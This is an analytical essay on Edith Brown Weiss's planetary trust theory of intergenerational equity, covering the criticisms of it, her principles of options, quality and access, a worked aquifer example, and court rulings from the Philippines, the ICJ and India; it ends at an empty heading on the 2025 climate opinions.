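# Edith Brown Weiss's planetary trust and her principles of intergenerational equity

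## The planetary trust and its unborn beneficiaries

The planetary trust is a theory about what people now alive owe to people not yet born. Under the theory, each generation holds the Earth's natural and cultural resources as a trustee for later generations, and is also a beneficiary entitled to use them. Edith Brown Weiss, an American international lawyer who became a professor at Georgetown University, published the idea in a 1984 article and expanded it into a book in 1989. Soon afterwards she served as associate general counsel for international activities at the US Environmental Protection Agency.

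Brown Weiss was responding to the new power of a single generation, by the late twentieth century, to change the whole planet irreversibly. Earlier damage could be severe but stayed regional. In *Our Rights and Obligations to Future Generations for the Environment*, Brown Weiss (1990) recalls that centuries of irrigation without proper drainage turned much of the fertile Tigris–Euphrates valley into desert. Future generations would bear the harm from planetary changes but had no part in the decisions behind them. They cannot vote, sue or bid in markets, and in *Sharing Water Resources with Future Generations*, Brown Weiss argues that the discount rate, which economists use to mark down future costs and benefits, does too little to represent them.

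### What the theory borrows from trust law

In *The Planetary Trust*, Brown Weiss (1984) argues that the human species holds the planet's resources in trust for all generations. Each generation must keep the resource base diverse and pass on the planet in no worse condition than it received it. (She later grouped these duties under three principles: conservation of options, conservation of quality and conservation of access.) She used trust law to fill in the details, since it has long dealt with people who hold wealth for those who come after them.

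In English and American law, the founder of a trust, called the settlor, transfers assets to a trustee, who becomes their legal owner but must manage them for the beneficiaries on the settlor's terms. Most private trusts need beneficiaries whom a court can identify, and most must end within a set period, so they are a poor model for the planet. The charitable trust is a much closer fit, as Gaba (2003) concedes in *We Do Not Hold the Earth in Trust* before attacking the analogy.

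Suppose a landowner leaves a farm in trust to support the poor of a parish. Nobody needs to know who the poor will be in 2150, and the trust may last forever. The poor generally cannot take a bad trustee to court. According to CALI's law textbook *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, the state attorney general or another public official does that. A trust for unborn generations would also need to allow for unknown beneficiaries, have no end date and rely on a public enforcer.

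Unlike the parish charity, the planetary trust has no landowner or deed. Brown Weiss answered in 1984 that each generation makes an "implied declaration" that it holds the planet for later ones, an intention she found in cultures and religions across the world. Gaba, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, thinks the lack of an actual settlor defeats the idea, because the settlor's intention creates a trust and determines its purpose and terms. Brown Weiss gives the purpose as sustaining the welfare of future generations, but Gaba argues that calling the arrangement a trust doesn't explain why that purpose binds the living. If they had implicitly agreed to it, their obligation would come from a kind of social contract rather than from a trust. He adds that moral obligations don't require a trust, since he has obligations to his dog without holding his assets in trust for it.

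He is right that the trust cannot be the source of the duty. In places Brown Weiss claimed less, offering a framework that institutions might adopt and warning against importing the "minutiae" of American trust law. A person convinced on other grounds that the living have duties to the unborn could still find the trust a good description of the form those duties take.

The trust analogy is strained even as a description, because the trustee is also a beneficiary. Trust law allows this, and it works for a family estate because the deed usually specifies who gets what and a court can intervene if the trustee takes too much. Without a deed, the default rule is that the trustee should act impartially and give "due regard" to each successive beneficiary, which gives almost no guidance on how much oil one generation may burn. Some other default rules work against conservation. A trustee ordinarily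 has to make the assets productive and may sell them to do so. With a dwindling asset such as an oilfield, the trustee must either spread the proceeds among the beneficiaries or convert the asset into something lasting. A generation that felled a forest and invested the money could therefore count as a prudent trustee unless the terms of the trust forbade the sale, and Brown Weiss has to argue for such a term.

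The planetary trust also lacks the supervision that an ordinary charity has. *Restricted Charitable Gifts*, an article in the *Albany Law Review*, explains that the attorney general represents the public's interest in a charity and the courts decide whether its purposes may change. No officer or court has such authority over a whole generation of humankind. As substitutes, Brown Weiss proposed an ombudsman and a guardian who would speak for future generations in legal proceedings. *Beyond Fairness to Future Generations* (Barresi, 1997) also summarises her scheme for Planetary Rights Commissions, which would hear complaints from states. The living generation, as trustee, would have to create, staff and pay for all of these, so they would be much less independent of the trustee than an attorney general is.

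### The argument for the duty

If the trust does not generate the duty, the duty needs another basis. Brown Weiss's argument for it starts with the equality of generations, moves to the idea of a partnership, and ends with a rule that people would choose without knowing when they would live.

Brown Weiss starts from equality among generations. Her core proposition in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989) is that people hold the planet in common with every other generation, past and future, and that no generation has a superior claim. Her later *A Reply to Barresi's "Beyond Fairness to Future Generations"* applies this equality both to the entitlement to use the environment and to the obligation to care for it. The premise is hard to deny for natural resources, since nobody made the oceans or earned the right to be born earlier. Brown Weiss also finds support in John Locke, who let a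 person take from the commons where "enough, and as good" remained for others. She draws as well on Islamic law and on African customary law, which treats the living as tenants with obligations to their ancestors and descendants.

Barresi, who called the book the most important legal work on its subject, was unimpressed by this survey. The Western industrial democracies had done the most to deplete the ozone layer and warm the climate, and only they could pay for a remedy, so in his view their traditions were the ones that mattered. He thought they would have avoided most of their environmental problems if they had taken Locke's condition seriously. This is a fair point about how likely governments are to act, but it does little to weaken the premise, which could be true even if everyone ignored it.

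A better worry is how much follows from equality between generations. Particular people made the paintings, languages and laws that Brown Weiss counts among the cultural resources, and it is less obvious that these people held their creations in common with everyone who would ever live. Equal standing also leaves open how much each generation must pass on. Daniel Farber and Paul Hemmersbaugh, in a passage that Gaba quotes, observe that we would not necessarily call very rich parents irresponsible for leaving their children only moderately rich.

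Brown Weiss takes the idea of partnership from Edmund Burke, who in 1790 described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those still to be born. Burke was defending inherited institutions against the French Revolution. Brown Weiss extends his idea to the planet and defines the partnership's purpose as the well-being of every generation, which requires maintaining the ecological systems they all depend on.

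Unborn generations cannot bargain as ordinary partners can. Barresi analyzed this problem using contract law. If the living promise to use the Earth sustainably and a future generation promises only to accept the benefit, it has given nothing in return and there is no contract. If it promises to do the same for its own successors, both sides offer something, but people who do not yet exist cannot make promises. Barresi therefore proposed a contract among the living alone, in which each promises the others to use the Earth sustainably and the unborn are third-party beneficiaries. He thought people would sign because evolution has made them care about their descendants, though they care less as the kinship grows more distant.

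Brown Weiss replied that a contract between individuals suits Western legal thought better than African or Eastern thought, and that a biological instinct is a poor foundation because humans could lose it. The second reply is stronger, because explaining why people happen to care about their grandchildren does not establish what they owe to strangers five centuries away. Still, Barresi shows that "partnership" is a figure of speech here, which expresses a shared purpose but supplies no terms.

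The trust's terms come from a thought experiment. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would occupy in it. In an early paper on climate, reprinted in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law* (2008), Brown Weiss imagines a generation that does not know whether it comes early or late in the sequence of generations. Its members would want a planet no poorer than any other generation's, and the freedom to use it. From this she derives the rule that each generation must pass the planet on in no worse condition than it received it, with fair access to its resources.

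Brown Weiss elsewhere uses the word "presumably" to introduce the rule that each generation should pass on the planet in no worse condition than it received it, and the rule calls for some caution. Rawls's own chapter on justice between generations arrived at a principle of saving, under which earlier generations put something aside until just institutions are secure. Behind the veil of ignorance, people who expected steady technical progress might accept thinner soils in return for better medicine, while people who feared being born after several careless generations would insist on a minimum standard. To arrive at Brown Weiss's rule, they would have to be especially careful about the planet, presumably because some natural losses cannot be undone. That care is sensible, but it is an extra premise about the world and does not follow from the veil of ignorance.

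Brown Weiss holds that each generation must help repair damage done before it arrived. If polluters spoiled a lake fifty years ago, the living must help to clean it, though they may use bonds to spread the cost over several generations. Read literally, the rule would also excuse them from this duty, because a generation that inherits a poisoned lake could leave it poisoned and still comply. The duty follows more easily from equality, since without it people born after the polluters would get less than people born before them.

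The rule looks more attractive next to the two models that Brown Weiss rejects. Under the preservation model, the living may change nothing. She sees this model in wilderness statutes and in the old English doctrine that a river's natural flow must remain undisturbed. It may suit a few unique places, but poor countries could not develop under it. One defence of the opposite model, opulent consumption, is that there may be no tomorrow, so people might as well consume now. Another is that high consumption today creates wealth that later generations will inherit. Brown Weiss objects that this model does not account for environmental costs or the need for sustainable use.

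That is enough to answer the first defence. The second needs a fuller answer, because someone who offers it may fully accept a duty to the future and believe that leaving factories and knowledge is the best way to fulfil it. The disagreement is then largely about what wealth can replace, as in the earlier example of the trustee who sells the forest.

### D'Amato's objection

Everything so far assumes a definite set of future people who could inherit a better or a worse planet from the living. Anthony D'Amato, a law professor at Northwestern University, denied that such a set exists in a 1990 debate in the *American Journal of International Law*. Brown Weiss and another lawyer, Lothar Gündling, replied to him.

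D'Amato (1990), in *Do We Owe a Duty to Future Generations to Preserve the Global Environment?*, based his argument on the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Every person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if a couple conceives a month later, they have a different child. Many decisions unrelated to family planning affect who meets and has children with whom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* points out, and so they help determine which people will exist.

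Parfit had originally assumed large-scale interventions, such as a national policy on resources. D'Amato used chaos theory to extend the argument to interventions of any size. In a chaotic system, small initial differences can lead to very different later outcomes. Nye, in *Chaos and Constraints*, recalls the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's example of a butterfly in Brazil whose wingbeat sets off a tornado in Texas. On this argument, even the smallest environmental measure will, given enough time, change when everybody is conceived.

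If the living give something up purely for the sake of the people of 2150, D'Amato argued, the people who would otherwise have lived then will never exist. The sacrifice "destroys the very persons you claim to protect." The people who do live in 2150 are no better off for it, because without it they would not have existed. D'Amato concluded that the sacrifice helps nobody, and that if helping future people was its only moral justification, it has none.

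"Destroys" is too strong, because failing to conceive a person does not destroy them and leaves no victim to complain. The claim that the policy makes no particular future person better off is more careful and much harder to dismiss.

D'Amato faulted existing theories for tying environmental protection to human benefit. He was not defending waste; he thought the theories should have started from a moral relationship with nature itself. He suspected that much of our moral sense comes from judging thousands of observed situations by their likeness to one another, and that some of this happens before we have words for it. Brown Weiss answered that her theory, though concerned with fairness among humans, treats them as part of the natural system, with a special obligation to keep it intact. She also took D'Amato to be recommending a return to natural instincts, which he denied.

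Brown Weiss replied directly to the non-identity argument by pointing out that practically every decision of government and business changes who will be born (Gündling made a similar point). If that were an objection, she argued, it would count against all of them. D'Amato agreed that decisions have this effect but rejected her conclusion. He said that we can judge most decisions by their effects on people already here, and that his argument applies only to policies whose sole justification is that they will benefit future generations.

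Even with that restriction, D'Amato's reasoning leads to an ugly result. Suppose a government buries toxic waste in drums that will hold for two hundred years and then leak, and everyone now alive benefits. A ban on the drums would protect only people in the far future, so by D'Amato's reasoning it would have no moral justification. Most people will find it easier to believe that the reasoning contains a mistake. Partridge, a philosopher who wrote about the puzzle in 2002, credits his colleague Alan Carter with showing that it applies equally to utilitarianism, Aristotelian perfectionism, theories of rights and Rawls's theory of justice. If so, the puzzle is not a special problem for the planetary trust. Parfit never thought it made pollution permissible. He concluded that such policies must be wrong for some reason other than making particular people worse off.

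### Rights that belong to a class

In the second part of her reply, Brown Weiss argues that each generation holds, as a class, what she calls planetary rights, which match the duties of the living. She assigns them to generations because if only individuals could hold them, future people, who do not yet exist, could hold none. These rights do not depend on how many people there will be or who they are, and Brown Weiss says we can define their content by objective criteria, drawn from what we know of the natural system and what keeps it robust. Once a generation is alive, its members acquire individual rights of access to the environment and individual obligations to look after it.

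D'Amato replied by asking readers to decide whether a group is still the same group after other people have replaced all its members, and whether anyone can claim to have preserved it.

The philosopher Thomas Schwartz had already addressed this issue in 1979. In a passage quoted by Carter, he accepted that the same society could have had different members, and that a bad policy could leave it worse off, with a lower standard of living. But he argued that there is no ethical ground for preferring a policy that is better for something we call a society if it is better for no person in it. This goes deeper than D'Amato's question because Schwartz grants that the group survives and still questions why anyone should care.

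"A class" can mean two things. It can mean a collective being with interests beyond those of its members, and Schwartz's objection is strong against that idea. It can also mean a description that different people can satisfy, such as "the poor of the parish". Trustees who squander the farm in 2030 fail the poor of 2150. They could not defend themselves by showing that honest management would have led to other people being born and becoming poor, because the trust was for whoever met the description. Partridge comes close to this reading when he says that we can deal with future generations only as a class, identified by general human characteristics.

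On this second reading, D'Amato's question loses most of its force. Whoever is alive in 2150 has a claim to a planet in no worse condition than earlier generations received. If the planet is in worse condition, those people have been denied something they were due, even though no other policy would have given them a better life. Brown Weiss gives up the natural explanation of the wrong, that somebody has been made worse off. Some philosophers will reply that a person who owes their existence to a policy, and is glad to be alive, has little to complain of. The answer has to be that the person was due their share anyway, which depends on the premise that generations are equal.

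Class rights also pose legal difficulties. Barresi objected that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and most of the treaties modelled on it overwhelmingly concern individual rights, with the African Charter as the main exception. Brown Weiss conceded that group rights may cause trouble for countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, but noted that Latin American scholars widely accept them. It is also unclear who belongs to the class, and Nolan's 2024 *Children and Future Generations' Rights before the Courts* found no authoritative legal definition of "future generations". Brown Weiss defines the present generation as everyone now living, including children.

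### Duties without rights

Brown Weiss concedes that one could drop the rights and keep the duties. The nineteenth-century English legal theorist John Austin recognised "absolute" duties, which are owed to no determinate person and have no corresponding rights. These included duties towards humankind at large. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen offers another basis for duties without rights. The philosopher Bryan Norton, whom Brown Weiss cites, went further and recommended dropping the rights. He argued that if only individuals can have rights, it is better to speak of a general obligation towards the integrity of environmental systems than to stretch the language of rights to cover people who may never exist.

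Brown Weiss resists a duty without rights because she thinks the living might treat it as "noblesse oblige", the generosity of the well placed towards those below them. If future generations have rights, she writes, we must consider their interests from their own point of view. Her worry about attitudes is reasonable, but the argument is weaker as a point about law, as the charitable trust shows. The poor of the parish cannot sue, yet nobody thinks that the trustees support them as a favour, because the attorney general can take the trustees to court. An enforcer makes a duty firmer than generosity, and the planetary trust lacks one whether or not we say that the unborn have rights.

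Brown Weiss therefore loses little by falling back on a duty without a corresponding right. The living would have to do the same things, and she would no longer need to explain how a class of people who do not yet exist can hold a right. But this does not answer D'Amato, who challenged the justification for the sacrifice. A duty based on doing future people good faces the non-identity problem just as a right does. Norton avoids the problem by basing the duty on the natural systems themselves, and D'Amato, in his own way, does something similar. Brown Weiss can avoid it too if she bases the duty on fairness, because a generation that takes more than its share acts unfairly whichever people come after it.

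## The three principles of options, quality and access

Brown Weiss argues that each generation must pass on the planet in no worse condition than it received it. This rule is too general to determine, for example, whether a town may drill another well. Her principles of options, quality and access are meant to make it specific enough to apply.

Brown Weiss sets four criteria for any such principle. It should let the living use resources without doing great harm to future generations, but not require great sacrifices from the living. Its application should be reasonably clear. It should not require anyone to predict what future generations will value. Where it applies internationally, it should be consistent with the values and traditions of different countries. Collins (2007), in *Revisiting the Doctrine of Intergenerational Equity in Global Environmental Governance*, defends the doctrine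 but regrets that the criteria leave out fairness between rich and poor countries, which Brown Weiss adds only later.

The criterion about values addresses a common objection, that the living cannot owe future people anything in particular because nobody knows what they will want. Their wants will also depend partly on what they inherit, and people may not miss a forest they never saw. Collins replies that people in a thousand years will most likely still need to breathe, drink and eat. She also quotes the philosopher Brian Barry, who thought our descendants were unlikely to want skin cancer or soil erosion. These arguments are enough to justify protecting air and drinking water, but they give weaker grounds for protecting a forest or a dying language.

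Brown Weiss proposes leaving future people a wide range of resources and letting them choose. A list of protected rivers, species and buildings would be clearer, but whoever drew it up would have to guess what later generations will care about. A principle that avoids this guess has to be more general, so the demand for clarity conflicts with the ban on prediction.

### What the principles require

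Conservation of options requires each generation to keep the natural and cultural resource base diverse, so that later generations can solve their own problems and live by their own values. Brown Weiss wants to keep the kinds of diversity that make the system most robust, rather than as much diversity as possible. She notes that a single-crop landscape is vulnerable to a change in climate, but that maximising diversity can make an ecosystem unstable. In *Intergenerational Fairness and Water Resources* (1993), she allows a generation to comply by conserving a resource, using it more efficiently or developing substitutes for it, so the present stock of resources does not have to stay unchanged. The economist Talbot Page had a similar idea. He argues in *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity* that thinking in terms of opportunity comes closer to our ordinary sense of fairness than discounting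 future costs does.

Conservation of quality requires each generation to leave the environment, on balance, in no worse condition than when it received it. The principle allows change and some damage. For example, pristine water may become less clean if polluted water elsewhere becomes cleaner. To explain why quality needs its own principle, Brown Weiss compares the planet to a trust's investments, which may all be excellent but too similar, or varied but poor. Likewise, a region with a river, a lake and a well has a diverse water supply, but all three may be contaminated.

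Conservation of access requires each generation to give its members equitable access to what it has inherited and to preserve that access for later generations. It does not require everyone to consume the same amount. In Barresi's summary, wealthier countries and communities must help poorer ones pay for conservation, gain access to the inheritance and protect themselves from environmental harm.

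Brown Weiss gives two reasons for including the living poor in a doctrine about the future. First, if the doctrine left them out, a generation could let some communities enjoy the planet while others did all the work of looking after it, and still claim to have been fair to its successors. Second, she regarded poverty as a primary cause of ecological damage. Bustami, in a dissertation on intergenerational equity, notes that later research has rejected this second claim, but the first reason does not depend on it.

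Brown Weiss set out the principles of options and quality in the 1984 article and added access in the 1989 book. She also softened her wording. In the book she already wrote of diversity "comparable" to that of earlier generations, and by 2008 she was writing of comparable options, quality and access. Something comparable need not be the same, and perhaps not quite as good, so the word allows more exchange than "no worse" does.

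In the book she also derives five more specific duties:

- to conserve resources, both renewable and non-renewable;
- to ensure equitable access to them and use of them;
- to avoid adverse impacts on the environment;
- to prevent disasters, limit the damage and give emergency aid;
- to compensate for environmental harm.

The state guarantees these duties and owes them to the future nationals of other states as well as its own. As Collins explains, the duty to conserve usually permits development, though endangered species and unique natural resources may need strict preservation. The duty to avoid adverse impacts includes procedural duties to give notice, consult people and assess long-term effects in advance. The duty about disasters is also partly procedural. Brown Weiss recalls that after a spill from the Sandoz chemical factory on the Rhine, countries downstream waited more than 24 hours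 for any notice, although an international agreement on the river provided for it.

### An aquifer that empties in fifty years

Brown Weiss applied the principles to groundwater. In the example here, all the numbers are invented except one, which is hers. Suppose an aquifer, a layer of rock or sand that holds water underground, contains 100 units of water. Rain restores 1 unit a year, and the farms and towns above it pump out 3, so the aquifer loses 2 units a year and is empty in 50 years. After that, people can pump only the 1 unit a year that rain restores, a third of what they pumped before.

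Conservation of options, Brown Weiss suggests, could mean keeping a variety of supplies, including desalination, and reconsidering the subsidies that make water cheap for farmers. It could also mean a moratorium on pumping aquifers faster than they refill, which here would cut pumping from 3 units to 1. This might hurt the farmers less than it seems. Brown Weiss mentions irrigation ditches in the American West that lose 70 per cent of their water, and this is the one real figure. If all 3 units ran through such ditches, only 0.9 of a unit would reach the fields. Repaired ditches that lost 10 per cent would deliver the same 0.9 from a single unit. (This assumes that the lost water evaporates. If it seeps back into the aquifer, the saving is smaller.)

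Conservation of quality may become urgent long before the aquifer is empty. Near a coast, seawater can enter as the water level falls, and this is hard to reverse at an acceptable cost. If the salt arrives when 40 units are left, those units become unfit for drinking or irrigation, and the usable water runs out after 30 years instead of 50. The present generation could try to make up for this by cleaning a polluted river nearby, since the principle allows gains in one place to balance losses in another.

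Conservation of access affects the price of water. Brown Weiss writes that Americans generally pay for the transport and treatment of water but not for the water itself, which speeds up depletion. She wants the living to pay the full cost, so that the real price is not significantly higher for later generations. Suppose people use three units of water a year from an aquifer, and rain restores one. Pumping and treatment cost $1 a unit, and the only replacement, desalinated seawater, costs $5. Today's users pay $3 a year. Once the aquifer is empty, later users will pay $1 for the unit that rain restores and $10 for two desalinated units, or $11 in all. A price that covered depletion would add $4, the extra cost of replacement, for each of the two units that rain does not restore, so today's users would also pay $11 a year.

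Equal prices are not enough, because what happens to the extra $8 a year also matters. If the government spends it on tax cuts, later users pay what their predecessors paid but inherit an empty aquifer. If it saves the money, it will have at least $400 after 50 years, and a real return of 2 per cent would then cover the extra cost of desalination indefinitely. Brown Weiss raises the idea of trust funds for future generations, but leaves open whether they or other forms of compensation would be adequate.

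Discounting would make the charge much smaller. At 3 per cent a year, $4 in fifty years' time is worth about 91 cents today. That amount would cover the future cost only if somebody invested it at 3 per cent and left it alone for fifty years.

Options and access can conflict when the people who depend on the aquifer are poor. If two of the three units irrigate export crops, the government can cut those without touching the drinking water. But if all three supply drinking water to poor towns, a cut to one unit would leave people short of water now, and continued pumping would empty the aquifer before their grandchildren could use it. Brown Weiss recognises this conflict and gives much the same example, but says only that "means need to be developed" to reconcile the two claims. The principle of access can even conflict with itself, because a price that covers depletion may be more than a poor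 household can afford. A cheap basic allowance would make the water affordable but wouldn't end the shortage.

Under the duty of the rich to help, a wealthier region could pay the extra $8 a year for desalinated water, and the towns could stop draining the aquifer. If it refuses, the doctrine has no explicit order of priority between the towns' present needs and the interests of later generations. Collins points out that Brown Weiss presumes the world can meet everyone's present needs and still pass on the planet in no worse condition. This may be false in some cases, such as the use of the pesticide DDT against malaria in Africa, which Collins notes saves lives now but may damage health and wildlife later. Brown Weiss's criterion that the living need not make great sacrifices suggests that the poor towns should have their drinking water, and that the living should make good the loss to later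 generations in some other form.

### What can replace a lost resource

That other form would usually be money, technology or knowledge. The hardest question about Brown Weiss's principles is how much of it she can accept, but she has to accept some. Suppose that rain does not refill the aquifer, as with some groundwater in northern Africa and the United States. She extends planetary rights to all future generations, and 100 units divided equally among an unlimited number of generations gives each of them nothing. Collins prefers to plan for six to twelve generations. With twelve, each would get about 8 units, less than three years' supply at the present rate of pumping. Either nobody may use the water, which is the preservation model that Brown Weiss rejects, or those who use it must leave something else behind. She suggests that a generation which depletes such an aquifer may have to pay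 for research into using water more efficiently and finding other supplies at fair prices.

She applies the same reasoning to quality. According to Bustami, the book allows a reasonable amount of degradation if later generations receive benefits in exchange, such as more capital and the knowledge to develop substitutes. Economists use "weak sustainability" for the view that other wealth can replace natural resources, and "strong sustainability" for the rival view that some natural resources must be preserved even if other wealth is passed on.

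Wilfred Beckerman, an economist whom Howarth quotes, called sustainable development "either morally repugnant or logically redundant." Brown Weiss's principles face a similar dilemma. If they forbid replacing natural resources with other wealth, poor people must leave resources in the ground however much they need them. If they allow it without limit, they require only that later generations be as well off overall, and someone who defends high consumption today can promise that they will be, because they will inherit factories and savings. She needs a middle position that lets the living exchange some resources for other wealth but requires them to keep others.

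Weiss writes that there are "no substitutes for fresh water", yet she counts desalination among the supplies that a generation might develop. The two statements are compatible because desalination replaces a source of fresh water, not the water itself. This suggests judging a replacement by whether it does what the original resource did. A desalination plant can supply the towns that used to rely on an aquifer, as long as someone maintains it and pays for the energy. But it does not feed the rivers and wetlands that the aquifer fed, and neither does a fund of $400.

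Permanent losses call for more caution because nobody can undo the mistake if the living are wrong about a substitute. The living may not even know what they are losing. Brown Weiss's example is helium-bearing natural gas, which producers burned off before anyone recognised its value, so no depletion charge could have covered that value. Other losses are permanent for practical purposes. Lake Superior, for example, may need a century to flush out contamination.

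Brown Weiss thought the living would have to forecast both new technology and the points at which natural systems break down. Bustami warns that technology has often added to environmental damage, and that too much confidence in it could push the planet past irreversible thresholds. Collins argues that gambling on a future replacement for air or water would violate the precautionary principle, which favours caution when the science is seriously uncertain. The safest reading of Brown Weiss is therefore that a substitute counts only if it already exists and works, at least where the loss would be permanent. Even that is demanding, since almost every mine destroys something permanently, so somebody has to judge which losses are serious enough for the stricter rule.

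Brown Weiss says that people can use objective criteria and indices to compare the environment from one generation to the next. This is plausible for a single aquifer, since engineers can measure the water level and the salt. Comparing the whole planet also requires deciding how much restored wetland makes up for a dead coral reef, which measurement alone cannot settle. Collins thinks one could fairly call the idea of "overall" global quality so vague as to be meaningless. She notes that Brown Weiss herself admits that weighing the net effects will take a more detailed framework.

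Brown Weiss (2024), in *Marshalling the Planetary Trust*, calls for better monitoring and for "intergenerational assessments" of how present actions affect the future. The living would be assessing their own conduct, and they have an interest in a favourable result. An independent body can reduce this problem. Brown Weiss describes a 2014 case in which India's Supreme Court ordered an expert committee to determine a ceiling for annual iron ore extraction in the state of Goa and made a trust fund for future generations a condition of mining. The ceiling slows the loss of ore, and the fund gives later generations some compensation for what has been mined. Compensation works better for iron ore, which has a market price, than it would for a coral reef.

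### Is the doctrine too vague?

Some critics find the whole doctrine vague, not just the idea of overall quality. Bustami counts the international lawyer Vaughan Lowe among those who find its legal content unclear, and quotes Zena Hadjiargyrou as saying that intergenerational equity "has proven to be chaotic" both in concept and in practice. The word "equity" adds to the vagueness because, as *International Environmental Law and the Achievement of Intragenerational Equity* notes, it has no agreed meaning and can even have contradictory ones.

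The best reply is that much of the vagueness lies in the treaties and declarations that mention future generations, rather than in Brown Weiss's doctrine. Many express concern for future generations without saying what anyone must do. *Giving a Voice to Future Generations* describes this as an "indeterminate awareness" of their interests, which falls well short of her intricate principle. Hadjiargyrou makes partly the same complaint in another passage that Bustami quotes, where she objects that legal documents contain only elements of the concept. Brown Weiss's own version gives officials definite questions they can answer about an aquifer, such as how fast the water is falling, when the salt will arrive, what replacement will cost and who will be unable to pay. A government that drains the aquifer, charges nothing for depletion and develops no other supply breaches the doctrine on any reasonable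 interpretation.

Lawyers also rely on general standards in other areas of law. Nobody could list every negligent act in advance, so courts have defined "reasonable care" case by case. But they could do this because people brought them cases and obeyed their rulings, and the planetary trust has no such court. The reply therefore works best for local resources and obvious breaches. A government cannot use the three principles to determine how much forest it may give up in exchange for a given amount of new knowledge.

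## Intergenerational equity in international and national law

Courts and governments could make Brown Weiss's principles more precise by applying them, but most of the law on future generations owes her little. Governments expressed concern for posterity long before she wrote. They recognised an interest in safeguarding whale stocks for future generations in the preamble to the 1946 whaling convention, and accepted a responsibility to protect the environment for future generations in the 1972 Stockholm Declaration. The image of a trust is also older than her 1984 article. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 refers to each generation as "trustee of the environment for succeeding generations." In *Marshalling the Planetary Trust*, Brown Weiss mentions similar wording in Papua New Guinea's 1975 constitution and a 1977 Philippine decree.

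Concern for future generations usually appears in preambles and non-binding declarations. The 1992 UN climate convention mentions future generations in its operative text, but the wording is only that states "should" protect the climate for their benefit. At least 81 national constitutions reportedly have provisions on future generations, and some of these impose real duties. A general duty to posterity still requires much less than Brown Weiss's three principles of conservation of options, quality and access. Showing that she influenced a legal text requires a citation of her work or a feature peculiar to it, such as those principles.

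### Where her influence is on record

The earliest clear example of a judge invoking intergenerational equity at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, dates from 1993. Denmark had sued Norway over the maritime boundary between Greenland and the Arctic island of Jan Mayen. Judge Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka wrote a separate opinion about equity, which he thought should apply both "horizontally" among the living and "vertically" towards later generations. In a footnote, he suggested that the Court could develop principles of intergenerational equity from its existing uses of equity, and he cited *In Fairness to Future Generations*.

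Weeramantry went further in later opinions. When the Court declined to hear New Zealand's 1995 challenge to French underground nuclear tests, he dissented, arguing that the Court should act as trustee of future generations' rights, much as a national court protects an infant who cannot speak. In a 1997 dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, he called trusteeship of the Earth's resources the first principle of modern environmental law.

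Brown Weiss cites Judge Weeramantry's opinions as evidence that international law is accepting her theory. In *Advocacy, Frame, and the Intergenerational Imperative*, Barresi (1998) replied that Weeramantry was writing only for himself and repeatedly cited Brown Weiss. The opinions show that she persuaded him, but they are weak evidence that anyone else had reached the same view independently.

A 1995 report by legal experts for the UN Commission on Sustainable Development comes closest to Brown Weiss's doctrine. The experts described the living as both trustees and beneficiaries of the Earth, and wrote that quality, options and access must be comparable across generations. Barresi thought such reports could be no better than the evidence behind them, and this one did not bind states. The UN Secretary-General also drew on her work in a 2013 report on solidarity between generations, but its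 practical proposals were modest.

### Oposa, nuclear weapons and Goa

National courts have had more power to order remedies. In *Oposa v. Factoran*, a group of Filipino children sued the environment secretary in 1990 to make him cancel every timber licence in the country and issue no more. They said the licences covered 3.89 million hectares. A trial judge dismissed the suit, partly because he thought the issue was political.

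The Philippine Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in 1993. It held that the children could sue for themselves, for the rest of their generation and for later generations, on the basis of "intergenerational responsibility". It also held that courts could enforce the constitutional right to a "balanced and healthful ecology", even though the constitution lists it among state policies rather than in the bill of rights.

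Brown Weiss writes that since this decision an executive order has cancelled 65 of the original leases, including some in old-growth rainforest. There is little reason to think that the ruling caused these cancellations. The Supreme Court cancelled no leases itself. It sent the case back to the trial court and required the children to bring in the licence holders as parties, but the children's side never pursued the case further. The government had also begun restricting logging before the judgment, with a ban in old-growth forests from 1992.

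The famous passage on unborn generations affected the result less than its reputation suggests, because the government had not disputed the children's standing and they could have relied on their own right to a healthy environment. Justice Florentino Feliciano agreed that the case should proceed but thought this right was too general to enforce. He wanted the children to identify a more specific one. Their lawyer, Antonio Oposa, later acknowledged that international lawyers cited the case constantly but Philippine lawyers hardly knew it.

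The ICJ as a whole first took future generations into account in 1996. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court answered that their threat or use would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that it could not decide about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. In applying the law, the Court thought it imperative to consider the weapons' ability to harm "generations to come". It also confirmed that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states.

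The Court took the suffering of future generations into account here when applying rules made for other purposes. The majority did not adopt a principle of intergenerational equity or give the unborn any rights, but Weeramantry did both in his dissent.

The Goa case produced the most practical measures. The Goa Foundation, an environmental group, asked India's Supreme Court to stop illegal iron ore mining in the state. In 2014 the Court found that the mining leases had expired in 2007, so the mining since then had been unlawful. It allowed mining to restart under new leases but capped output at 20 million tonnes a year until the expert committee reported. It also required a tenth of the proceeds from ore sales to go into a permanent fund for future generations.

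Putting a tenth of the ore's sale price into a fund follows Brown Weiss's reasoning that a generation which uses up a resource should leave something in its place, but a tenth may be far too little. In an invented example, a tonne of ore sells for $50 and costs $30 to extract, including a normal profit for the company. Extracting it uses up $20 of natural wealth, and the fund receives $5. Unless the government collects and saves the other $15, later generations inherit less than if the ore had stayed in the ground.

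The Court enforced its judgment in 2018 by cancelling 88 leases that Goa had renewed when it should have granted new ones, and mining stopped again. In a separate case about mining in the state of Odisha, the Court ordered the national government in 2017 to write a new mineral policy. The resulting 2019 policy describes minerals as a "shared inheritance", with the state as trustee for the people, and has a section on intergenerational equity.

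Brown Weiss counts more than 20 countries whose courts have invoked intergenerational equity or considered the interests of future generations. Her count therefore covers both intergenerational equity and the older, more general concern for future generations. Some of the rulings are bold. In 2018, for example, Colombia's Supreme Court ordered the government to draw up an "Intergenerational Pact" for the Amazon. But few courts have specified, as India's did, how much of a resource the living may take and what they must leave in return.

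### The climate opinions of 2025

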